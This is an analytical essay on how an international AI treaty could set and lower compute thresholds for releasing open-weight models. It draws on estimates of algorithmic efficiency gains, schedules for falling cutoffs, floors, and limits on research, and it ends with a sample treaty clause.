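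> Annex B sets the release cutoff. If the testers find that a model below the cutoff may have a capability listed in this treaty, the Director-General may lower the cutoff at once, to no less than one tenth of its level twelve months earlier. The Conference shall vote on the change within ninety days. The lower cutoff remains in force unless two thirds of the parties present and voting reject it. Any other increase requires a two-thirds majority that includes every member of the Executive Council.

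Under this rule, one government's objection would not allow the developer in the earlier example to publish on day 31. The drawback is that a mistaken reduction by the Director-General could stand with the support of just over a third of the voting parties. A developer whose harmless model fell between the old and new thresholds would then have to wait for the Conference to raise the threshold, or for the testers to clear the model if the treaty also has a capability test. The limit of one tenth caps the damage from a single mistake, but it would also prevent a larger emergency cut after a breakthrough that reduced training costs a hundredfold. In that case, the testers would need the power to block individual models while governments decided on a new threshold.

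## How fast a given capability becomes cheaper to train

To keep a compute cutoff at a fixed level of capability as training becomes more efficient, a treaty body needs to know the factor by which the required compute shrinks each year. If that factor is r, a capability that takes C₀ FLOP today will take this much after t years:

C = C₀ ÷ r^t

Researchers often report a halving time instead. If the requirement halves every h months, it falls by a factor of r = 2^(12 ÷ h) each year, so a halving time of eight months is about 2.8× a year. The trend is usually called algorithmic progress, although much of it probably comes from better training data.

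### Catching up with a known capability

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) separates frontier progress from catch-up progress. Frontier progress is how much better the best models would become if methods improved and compute stayed constant. It is hard to measure because it depends on training runs nobody carried out, such as an enormous one in 2012. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability someone has already reached. Researchers can estimate it from release dates, test scores and training compute.

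Later developers have the advantage of knowing that the capability is possible. They may also know how the first developer achieved it, and they can train on the first model's answers.

Catch-up progress matters more than frontier progress for a ban on open release. Suppose a treaty stops a laboratory from publishing a model trained with 10^25 FLOP that could help someone design a weapon. The ban works until another developer trains a model with the same ability using less compute than the cutoff and lawfully publishes it. Frontier progress matters more for a training cap meant to prevent superintelligence, because there is no existing superintelligence to copy.

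The treaty itself would affect how fast a given capability becomes cheaper to train. If it banned only open release, laboratories could keep training stronger closed models, and other developers could train their own models on the answers. An effective cap on training would prevent those stronger models from being built.

### Where the threefold figure comes from

In their notes to MIRI's agreement, Scher and colleagues cite a threefold gain each year. That is the rounded result of *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), a study of 231 models from 2012 to 2023. The researchers compared how well the models predicted text from Wikipedia and from an older collection, the Penn Treebank. In simplified form, they fitted this formula:

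L = (A ÷ N^α) × e^(−a × y) + (B ÷ D^β) × e^(−b × y)

L is the loss, or prediction error; N and D are the numbers of parameters and training tokens; and y is the number of years since a reference date. The first half is the error from too small a model, and the second half is the error from too little data. The constants a and b measure how fast each error shrinks when N and D stay the same, which reflects improvement in methods. Since compute is proportional to N × D, reductions in the two multiply. If the required parameters and the required data each halved every 16 months, the required compute would halve every eight months.

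The compute needed to train a model to a given capability halved every 8.4 months, by estimate (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3). That is a 2.7-fold reduction each year (1.8 to 6.3). The transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, by itself reduced the compute needed by an estimated factor of 7.2 (interval 3.3 to 45.7), equal to nearly two years of average progress.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still cites a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues for its estimate that training efficiency improves 2–6× a year. But the study covered only pre-training and only models up to 2023, before reasoning models appeared. It also could not determine whether developers had found better data or learned to use the same data better. Applying its trend to the whole period from 2014 to 2023 gives a total compute saving of about 22,000-fold, but Ho and colleagues observed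 no saving that large in their data, and they warn against assuming that very small models can match much larger ones.

### Newer and mostly higher estimates

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced text prediction with a single capability score, calculated from the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index uses the same approach. They assumed that capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. To convert gains in capability into savings in compute, they needed the slope of that line, k. They took it from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a generation share the same methods and data. The average slope was 0.168, and better methods were adding 0.297 to frontier models' scores each year at constant compute:

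r = e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate's weak point is k, which is based on only twelve models. The Llama 2 generation alone gives 4× a year, while Llama 3.1 gives 20×. With statistical error included, the range is 1× to 50× a year.

MIRI's estimate comes from a simpler method. Aaron Scher, the first author of MIRI's agreement, took a score that averages ten benchmarks and divided it into levels. For each level, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The lines showed the compute needed falling by between 2× and about 30,000× a year. The median was 16×, and an average weighted by his own judgment was about 60×. His overall estimate for catch-up progress was 20× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. He had previously believed it was 3×.

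A critic commenting on the post pointed out that the spread of slopes is a good reason to distrust the method. The critic also suspected that Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 were inflating the result, because both seem to have used a lot of compute inefficiently, which makes their successors look better by comparison. When Scher removed them, the result fell from 60× to 44×, while the median stayed at 16×. The critic accepted that 3× was too low for catch-up progress and predicted a nearly 13-fold fall between September 2025 and September 2026 at one high score level, where Scher predicted a 20-fold fall.

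The length of each series also matters, because one unusually good or bad model can greatly change the slope of a short series. Three of Scher's lines cover more than two years, and their slopes are 9×, 11× and 16× a year. The extreme slopes come from periods of about a year or less. Epoch AI gives a more extreme example, in which GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4 with a fifth of the compute and came out a month later. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

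*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) derives both slow and fast rates from one set of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Methods shared across the industry cut the compute needed for a given score on MMLU-Pro, a broad benchmark, by a factor of 7.5 between periods about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5× a year.

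The record for the smallest training run to reach a given score fell faster. For a fairly low score, 15% after correcting for guessing, it fell 50-fold among major developers and nearly 8,000-fold when Mertens and colleagues included small developers. A model first passed that score in January 2023, 26 months before the data end, so the two declines average about 6× and 60× a year. The 60× figure is the best support for MIRI's higher number, though it concerns a much weaker capability than a treaty would restrict.

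Models also vary widely around the average. Even after allowing for the developer and the release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as compute-efficient as one at the 10th. The first model to reach a restricted capability with less compute than a cutoff will probably be one of the efficient ones.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses an earlier study of image recognition, which found a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a well-known 2012 model. Better methods would have looked less important with an easier target, which early developers could have reached just by using more compute, whereas a harder target might have required an almost unlimited amount of compute with early methods. Developers also tune models to popular benchmarks, which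 exaggerates the gain in real ability.

The rate can also be estimated from prices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.2× a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8), based on the falling cost of running open models at a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The raw price of a fixed capability has fallen by between 9× and 900× a year. Raw prices are a poor guide to training compute, because developers can make a model cheaper to run by training a smaller one for longer, which can raise the training compute.

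A bigger source of disagreement is whether to count better data and learning from stronger models. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025) added different amounts of noise to training data and found, in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, that cleaner data could substantially reduce the model size, and so the compute, needed for a given loss. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger one, can save even more compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* cites DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities and took 3% of the compute to train. That is a saving of more than thirtyfold if regulators count only the final training run.

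Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models because they wanted to know how compute in the final run affects capability. Scher included them because developers who are catching up do learn from existing models. Scher's choice is the right one for a release cutoff that counts only the final run.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade to test where the 22,000-fold saving could have come from. At this scale, the improvements they tested together gave a saving of less than 10-fold, and adding others from the literature kept the total below 100-fold. Spread over the eleven years from 2012 to 2023, the total is at most about 1.5× a year.

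They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the older kind of network that transformers replaced, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. When they extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, the change from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and data reduced it by a further factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes made up 88% of the progress they could account for, which totaled about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year.

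If this result holds and methods save more compute only when training runs get bigger, a compute cap that stops runs from growing will also slow the savings. But the evidence is limited, because none of the transformers in the experiments had more than 29 million parameters, and the LSTM curves had to be extrapolated about five orders of magnitude beyond the data.

Researchers might also adapt to a cap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show the difference. Let T be training compute, A the quality of the algorithms and C the resulting capability. The usual assumption is:

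C = A × T

In that case, doubling A always doubles C. An extreme version of scale dependence is:

C = min(A, T) × T

With T fixed at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles C, but raising A from 10 to 100 leaves C unchanged until somebody builds a bigger cluster. The paper adds that past methods may have favored large runs because compute was growing so fast. If a treaty held compute constant for years, researchers would have more reason to look for methods that work well on small runs.

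The slow progress that Gundlach and colleagues found in small models and the 8,000-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found come from different kinds of measurement. Gundlach and colleagues tested network designs and training procedures, using the same data throughout. Mertens and colleagues compared finished products, whose developers could also use better data, fine-tuning and stronger teacher models. The results most likely differ because small models improved mainly through data and teacher models.

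### Results that hold across methods

| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Experiments extended to 2023 budgets | 2.1× | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 1.8–6.3× |
| *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* | Cost of running open models | 3.2× | 1.5–6.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared methods | 3.5× | – |
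| Mertens and colleagues | Smallest models at a low score | 6× or 60× | – |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmarks | 6× | 1–50× |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | Its author's judgement after reviewing the literature | 10× | 2–50× |
| Scher | Record-low compute at each score | 16× or 60× | 2–200× for his overall view |

All the central estimates in the table are above 2× a year, although the methods have different weaknesses, so a fixed cutoff would probably loosen at least fourfold in two years. Estimates of catch-up progress that include data, distillation and some post-training also tend to be higher than those for pre-training alone. For a release clause, 3× a year is therefore better treated as a cautious minimum than as the middle of the range.

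The lower estimates can look more certain than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree: Epoch AI's halving time of eight months for text prediction up to 2023; an informed guess of 4× a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei; and 3× a year from the price of running models. Since one is a guess and the other two measure different things, they don't confirm one another. Using updated data, Epoch AI now puts the upper end of the 2024 study's interval at 64× a year.

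A drafter who needs a single number for catch-up progress could reasonably use about 10× a year. That is the personal best guess of the researcher who reviewed the literature for Epoch AI's newsletter, and is close to the rates from Scher's longest series. A rate of 60× a year is possible for one year or for an easy capability, but there is little evidence that it could last at the capability level a treaty would restrict.

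### A 10^24 FLOP model after two years

Suppose a model takes exactly 10^24 FLOP to train when a treaty takes effect. Two years later, the compute needed to match it is 10^24 divided by the square of the yearly factor. At 3× a year, for example:

10^24 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The last two columns use MIRI's rough rental price and its assumptions about the sixteen H100s that its agreement would leave unmonitored. They do not account for any improvement in hardware.

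| Yearly factor | Compute needed after two years | Rough chip rental | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP | $110,000 | 81 days |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP | $28,000 | 20 days |
| 10× | 10^22 FLOP | $10,000 | 7 days |
| 60× | 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP | $280 | 5 hours |

*The Closing Window* (2026) puts historical rates between 3× and 60×. It warns that limits on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. At 3× or 6×, the run still uses more than 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which MIRI's agreement requires approval. At 10×, it is at the threshold. At 60×, a single H100 could do the training in a little over three days.

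The last row is hard to believe for this model. A run of 2.8 × 10^20 FLOP could train, for example, a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 31 billion tokens. That small model would have to match one trained with a third of DeepSeek-V3's compute. Small models have improved a lot, but none of these studies shows the required training compute falling that much in two years at that level of ability.

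### Improving a model that is already public

Cheaper training lets developers build new models, while other improvements raise the capability of weights that people have already downloaded. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) lists several, including fine-tuning, better prompts, tools and agent scaffolding (software that breaks a task into steps and has copies of the model carry them out). Of these, only fine-tuning adds training FLOP, often very little.

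In the studies that Epoch AI reviewed, single techniques applied after pre-training typically improved performance as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would have. On some science and mathematics tests, the early reasoning models gained the equivalent of about ten times more compute. If someone published a 10^24 FLOP model and others later gave it a tenfold improvement of this kind, it would perform on suitable tasks like a 10^25 FLOP model without the improvement, but its official compute count would hardly change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites an informal estimate by Anthropic that such techniques add a further 3× a year, but Anthropic published no reasoning for the figure. Multiplying it by Scher's catch-up rates or the 10× estimate would count some gains twice, because both already include some post-training.

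Stronger models can also help weaker ones without changing their weights. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), researchers had various models write scaffolds for a small closed model, GPT-5.4-mini, and tested it on 3,900 questions about what people in a story know or believe. The best scaffold greatly improved its accuracy, and scaffolds written by stronger models worked better than those GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself. Some of the gain came from exploiting patterns in the benchmark, so it may not carry over to other tasks. But the same approach would work on an open model, whose users could get better scaffolds from each new closed model.

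Users can also use more compute for each answer. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured how scores changed as models used more tokens. On a set of health questions, all six models stopped improving much within 16,000 tokens. On TerminalBench, a test of command-line work, all six were still improving at ten million tokens. All ten models tested on hacking-competition puzzles were still improving at the largest token budget, so the test did not establish the highest scores they could reach.

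## Whether the threshold should fall, and how fast

A release cutoff that stays at one number delays the open release of a capability but does not prevent it permanently. Suppose a closed laboratory is the first to reach some capability, with a training run of C FLOP, and a treaty forbids publishing any model above T. If the compute needed to match that capability falls by a factor of r each year, other developers can lawfully publish a model that has it after:

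Delay in years = log(C ÷ T) ÷ log(r)

If a capability now takes 10^26 FLOP to train and the cutoff is 10^24 FLOP, open models can lawfully reach it in 4.2 years if the compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year, or in two years if it falls by a factor of 10. If the cutoff falls as fast as the requirement, lawful open models never reach it. The case for lowering the cutoff therefore depends on how long the drafters want to keep a capability off the internet, which few of them have stated.

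### Proposals to lower the cutoff

The 2023 open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* calls for a procedure to lower compute thresholds as algorithms improve, but does not specify a rate. Its signatories include Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and Yi Zeng, a leading Chinese AI safety researcher, according to Content Engine's *Top AI and Policy Experts Call for an International AI Safety Treaty*.

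The Centre for Future Generations wrote in its advice for the Seoul summit that governments must adjust the threshold "downwards periodically", because both algorithms and hardware improve. Faster chips make a training run cheaper and shorter, but they don't change how many operations it takes. A drafter who lowers a FLOP cutoff because of better hardware is therefore holding the price of a banned model constant rather than its capability. That may be sensible if the worry is how many people can afford to train one, but it calls for a faster decline.

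In a note opening the document, the Centre also says that governments should raise the threshold if people come to consider models above it safe, so that the rules stay focused on systems of unknown safety. This instruction can apply at the same time as the one to lower the threshold. Suppose testers clear a model trained with 10^25 FLOP. A model trained with the same amount of compute a year later, using better methods, will be more capable, and nobody will have cleared it. Evidence of safety therefore supports permitting a level of capability, and officials would have to convert that level into FLOP again each year.

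According to the summary of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, both thresholds "will need to be lowered over time". But Article III only requires a yearly review and uses the neutral word "updated". A government could attend every review, oppose every reduction, and still comply with the treaty. Miotti's suggested statement for world leaders also promises to revise the limit without specifying a direction.

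Keep the Future Human would let the international agency lower the limit to compensate for better algorithms, but raise it only if that is safe. It gives "provable safety guarantees" as an example of the proof required. No AI developer can offer such guarantees today, so in practice the limit could only fall.

### How quickly a schedule bites

If a treaty lowers its cutoff by a constant factor each year, the cutoff after t years is:

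T(t) = T₀ ÷ r^t

Starting from 10^24 FLOP, it reaches lower levels after this many years:

| Yearly factor | 10^23 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | 10^21 FLOP | Unmonitored cluster shrinks from 16 H100s to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.1 | 4.2 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| 6× | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 10× | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 60× | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.7 |

Scher and colleagues point out that if training becomes three times as efficient each year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor under a ban on training shrinks to a third of its size each year. Within a few years, inspectors would have to watch ordinary consumer computers. The drafters doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

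With the cutoff at 10^22 FLOP, a single H100 could exceed it in about four months. If the monitoring threshold had fallen by the same factor of a hundred, it would be at 10^20 FLOP, and inspectors would have to approve jobs that a student could run on one H100 in 28 hours.

Enforcing a release ban at 10^22 FLOP would be easier, because officials would look for published files instead of hidden chips. But they would have trouble telling which files exceed the threshold. A model with three billion parameters reaches 10^22 FLOP when trained on about 560 billion tokens, and officials would have to get the token counts from thousands of developers.

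A cutoff of 10^22 FLOP would also restrict ordinary research. Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, a small model by current standards, took seventeen times that much compute to train. University groups could still train models of this size, but they could not post the weights for others to check their experiments. The Centre for Future Generations argued that its ban would not impede most research, because the open models that researchers use are typically below the threshold. That was reasonable at 10^25 FLOP, but it becomes less true each time governments lower the threshold, as the Centre also wants them to do.

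No schedule of this kind can run for decades. *A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for twenty years. At 3× a year, a cutoff of 10^24 would by then be:

10^24 ÷ 3^20 ≈ 2.9 × 10^14 FLOP

If the threshold kept falling in line with the efficiency trend, by the 2040s it would reach an amount of arithmetic that one H100 does in less than a second. Nobody expects developers to be able to train today's models with so little computation by then, so the trend has to slow at some point. A treaty that lowers the threshold at the trend's current rate, with no end date, will eventually ban nearly all machine learning.

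### A falling cutoff applied to released models

The table is a rough test using the ten open models compared earlier. It assumes that governments adopted the 10^25 release ban in May 2024 and lowered the threshold smoothly from then on. For the five models from 2026, it uses the threshold at the start of that year, which is the most lenient assumption.

| Model | Training FLOP | Cutoff at release, falling 3× a year | Cutoff at release, falling 10× a year |
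|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 8.3 × 10^24: banned | 6.7 × 10^24: banned |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 5.2 × 10^24: permitted | 2.5 × 10^24: banned |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^24: permitted | 2.1 × 10^24: banned |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5.5 × 10^23 | 2.6 × 10^24: permitted | 6.2 × 10^23: permitted |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.9 × 10^24 | 2.6 × 10^24: banned | 6.2 × 10^23: banned |
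| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24: banned | 2.5 × 10^23: banned |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24: banned | 2.5 × 10^23: banned |
| GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 | Unknown | 1.7 × 10^24: almost certainly banned | 2.5 × 10^23: banned |

A fixed cutoff of 10^25 might have missed GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the three models that reach the cyber line. If the cutoff instead falls by a factor of three each year, it bans all three, along with four models that don't reach the line. The number of models banned without reaching the line rises to six if the cutoff falls by a factor of ten each year, the same as with a fixed cutoff of 10^24.

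This is the best evidence for a falling cutoff, but it comes from ten models and one kind of danger, and it depends on a starting figure that happened to fit those models. If governments had started from 10^26 and cut it by a factor of three each year, they would have permitted V4-Pro and probably GLM-5.2.

### Limiting research instead

Scher and colleagues would let officials lower the thresholds, but they rely mainly on slowing algorithmic progress. Capability depends on both compute and algorithms, so if only compute were limited, better algorithms could still make models more capable. If restrictions on research cut the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency from 3× to 1.5×, a threshold that fell at the same rate would take eleven years to go from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP instead of four.

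Article VIII of MIRI's draft agreement restricts research into chip design, chip manufacturing, training spread across many sites, and better training methods for general-purpose AI. A division of the technical body classifies each restricted activity as "Controlled", which states must monitor, or "Banned". Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery, stays legal. MIRI says the list of methods approved for monitored runs would probably contain only those from before the agreement. Someone who secretly found a better method could then use it only on runs too small to be monitored.

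Governments would check compliance by interviewing researchers, following where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. The drafters think this is feasible because few people can do frontier research. But they estimate that about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences and that millions or tens of millions have basic technical knowledge. Tracking a few hundred key people is plausible, but it would be much harder to notice three graduate students with a good idea.

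The drafters cite American precedents, including the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen had worked it out. They acknowledge that the Act's constitutionality is unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have tested it. They also cite the arms-export rules that held back private use of cryptography until 1996, but the government gave up that restriction, so the example also counts against their case. Nuclear research also needs materials that are hard to get, while many ideas for training AI can be tested on a few chips.

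It would also be hard to separate research on applications from research on AI in general. If a medical-imaging team finds a way to train its networks with half the data, the method may work for language models too. The drafters admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that their restriction would have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

Even with strict enforcement, there would still be a risk of a sudden algorithmic advance like the transformer. Such a breakthrough might give officials very little warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas a steady decline would give them plenty.

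If a treaty bans only open release, limits on research would be far more burdensome than the ban they protect. A government that lets its companies train models of any size is unlikely to stop them from looking for better methods. The treaty's drafters therefore have to lower the threshold, accept that the ban is temporary, or rely on capability tests.

### Keeping the line at the frontier

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, instead urges regulators to focus on the most advanced systems of the day and use compute to identify them, since new dangers will probably appear there first. The largest training runs keep growing, so on this view the threshold should rise.

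That is a good argument for deciding which models to examine, because testers have limited time and the newest models hold the most surprises. It is a poor argument for deciding which models people may publish. Suppose a treaty banned open release only for models trained with more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. With the largest run at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the cutoff is 5 × 10^25. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, the cutoff is 8 × 10^26 two years later. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, a model at the new cutoff is as capable as one that would have taken this much with the original methods:

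8 × 10^26 × 3^2 = 7.2 × 10^27 FLOP

That is 144 times the original cutoff, so a model that was illegal to release in the first year would be legal to release in the third, although its weights would be just as dangerous.

The US government's Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, published in January 2025, set a threshold near the frontier to protect closed models. According to *The open weight paradox*, the rule controlled the export of weights from models trained with more than 10^26 operations. That was about twice the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time, so the rule affected only the next generation. It also exempted published weights, so a company could avoid the control by releasing its model openly.

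Export controllers have a reason to raise their threshold as open models improve. Once anyone can download a strong model, there is little point in guarding a weaker closed one, so a government could exempt every closed model weaker than the best open one. A ban on releasing open models can't set its threshold this way, because each release would raise the limit for the next. A marginal capability test, which measures only what a new model adds to those already available, has the same problem, since it allows a series of small steps to add up to a large one.

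Another reason to leave a cutoff unchanged is that society adapts. Large developers usually reach a capability first, which gives governments and companies time to prepare before it becomes cheap. Scher and colleagues reply that for some technologies attack is cheap and defence is nearly infeasible, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in cybersecurity, attackers could have better tools for a while.

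Britain's AI Security Institute found that open models trail closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capability, which is a short time to repair a country's software. A fixed cutoff that adds two to four years to that gap might be enough for hospitals and power companies to install better defences. It would protect much less against a model that helps novices make a virus, unless somebody used the time to develop vaccines or better screening. A single FLOP cutoff applies to both dangers, so the one that takes longer to defend against should determine how fast the cutoff falls. Separate capability tests would let the parties relax the rule for cyber models while keeping it for biology.

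### Four ways to move the cutoff

A treaty can lower the cutoff on a fixed schedule, dividing it by the same factor each year. Alternatively, officials can periodically estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability is falling and set a new cutoff. A third option is to index the cutoff to the least compute developers have used to match a chosen reference model, which requires no forecast. Any of these methods can include a floor below which the cutoff cannot fall.

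If a schedule divides the cutoff by s each year while the true factor is r, the error after t years is:

(r ÷ s)^t

The table applies this to a cutoff that starts at 10^24 FLOP and is meant to hold capability constant for three years. The review row assumes that each year officials correct the previous year's error and guess the next year's rate.

| Rule | Officials assume 3×, but the true rate is 10× | Officials assume 10×, but the true rate is 3× |
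|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 37 times too high | 37 times too low |
| Yearly review | Up to 3.3 times too high | Up to 3.3 times too low |
| Index | No forecast, but too high if nobody trains efficient small models | No forecast, but too low if one unusual model sets the record |
| Schedule with a floor at 10^22 | 37 times too high | 3.7 times too low |

Setting the cutoff too high is a worse mistake than setting it too low, because nobody can recall a published model. A drafter who has to guess should therefore assume a fairly fast decline and use a floor to limit the harm if the actual decline is slower.

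Yearly review has the smallest errors in the table, but only if the correction takes effect at once. If a vote and a notice period add a year, the error can reach a factor of 11. Governments can also stop a review from changing the threshold, as the amendment procedures showed, whereas a schedule lowers it even if they do nothing.

The index is attractive for a release ban because it responds to what developers have done. But developers vary so much in efficiency that one exceptionally efficient team, or one that had trained on the test questions, could lower the cutoff far below the level at which anyone else could match its results. A closed laboratory might do this deliberately to keep its open competitors off the market.

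Both problems would be less likely if the threshold fell only after three separate developers had matched the reference model, and then only to the highest of their three totals. The two more efficient models would be below the new threshold, so capability testers would have to assess them. Developers would also have a reason to hide efficient models, since declaring one could lower the threshold for their next. The testers would therefore need access to unreleased models, or at least the right to test published ones without the developer's help.

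### Small developers and legal certainty

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, one advantage of compute thresholds is that they spare small companies, academics and individuals. This advantage gradually disappears as the threshold falls. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would cover people who spend $10,000 on chips, and very few of them could also pay for a safety test.

Businesses that depend on open models already object to much milder rules. In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Meta and Mistral, asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas" (ComplexDiscovery, *Open weights, open questions*). Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that domestic rules against open weights would favour closed systems and let other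 countries lead in open models.

A treaty that bound both China and the United States would address much of the concern about other countries, especially if few countries refused to join. It would not address the concern about closed systems, because a large company could still sell access to a model that a small one may not publish, and lowering the threshold would put more models in that position. Free testing for small developers would help, because a harmless model could then get permission for release regardless of its training compute. The companies that sell closed access are the obvious candidates to pay for the tests.

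LawAI suggests that legislators who worry about an agency stretching its powers add a purpose clause stating how far future updates may go. One of its examples limits updates to models that are the most advanced to date in some domain, or that materially and substantially increase the risk of a named harm. The wording about harm is better for a drafter who wants the cutoff to fall. A cheap model that reproduces a two-year-old capability is not the most advanced in any domain, so the wording about advanced models would block the reductions that the treaty needs.

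Moving thresholds also make planning harder. Suppose a developer starts training a model of 8 × 10^23 FLOP when the cutoff is 10^24, and is ready to publish it eight months later. If the cutoff falls by a factor of three each year, it will by then be 4.8 × 10^23, and the release will be illegal. LawAI expects quantitative thresholds to become obsolete and need updating, so even a fixed threshold gives less lasting certainty than it appears to. But developers should be able to know when they start training whether they will be allowed to release the model.

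The remedy is to judge each model by the cutoff in force when its developer last trained it. The cutoff falls because new models get more out of the same compute. A finished model gains nothing from pre-training methods discovered afterwards, so the older cutoff is also the right one for it. Users may later find better prompts and tools for the model, but a drafter can allow for that in the capability tests. A developer could prove the training date by registering a hash of the model file when training ends. Any further training would bring the model under the newer cutoff.

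### What a floor concedes

If the threshold has a floor, developers will eventually be able to publish some dangerous small models without exceeding it. A capability that first took 10^26 FLOP would come within reach of a 10^23 floor after 6.3 years if the compute it needs falls 3× a year, after three years at 10×, and after 1.7 years at 60×. At 10× a year, lowering the floor to 10^22 would extend the delay from three years to four, but it would also restrict many more researchers.

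The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a decent precedent for leaving out what inspectors can't detect. Scher and colleagues note that it did not cover underground nuclear tests because they were hard to detect. Governments still reached an agreement on the tests they could detect. The comparison makes a floor look slightly better than it is, because anyone can get a model published below the floor, whereas an underground test does not give anyone else the bomb.

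The treaty therefore needs other protections below the floor, though none would work as well as keeping the weights private. Testers could examine small models that show warning signs, such as training on specialised biological data, and the ban on knowingly publishing a model with a listed capability should apply at any size. Governments would also have to guard the later steps towards a weapon, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders.

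For a release ban, 10^23 FLOP seems a reasonable floor. It is about $100,000 of chip time, which leaves most student and hobby projects alone, and a 10^24 starting cutoff would reach it in a little over two years at 3×. A clause that combines the schedule, the index and the floor might read:

> The release cutoff is 10^24 FLOP. It falls to one third of its previous level on each anniversary of entry into force. If the testers find that three independent developers have each matched the reference model in Annex C with less compute than the current cutoff, the cutoff falls to the highest of their three totals. It shall not fall below 10^23 FLOP. A model is subject to the cutoff in force when its developer last trained it. This article does not permit the publication of a model that the testers have found to have a listed capability.

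Dividing the threshold by three each year accounts for a cautious estimate of the decline, and the index accounts for any faster decline. The reference model should be the weakest one that the parties want to keep closed. If they can't agree on that model, they probably disagree about the ban's purpose.
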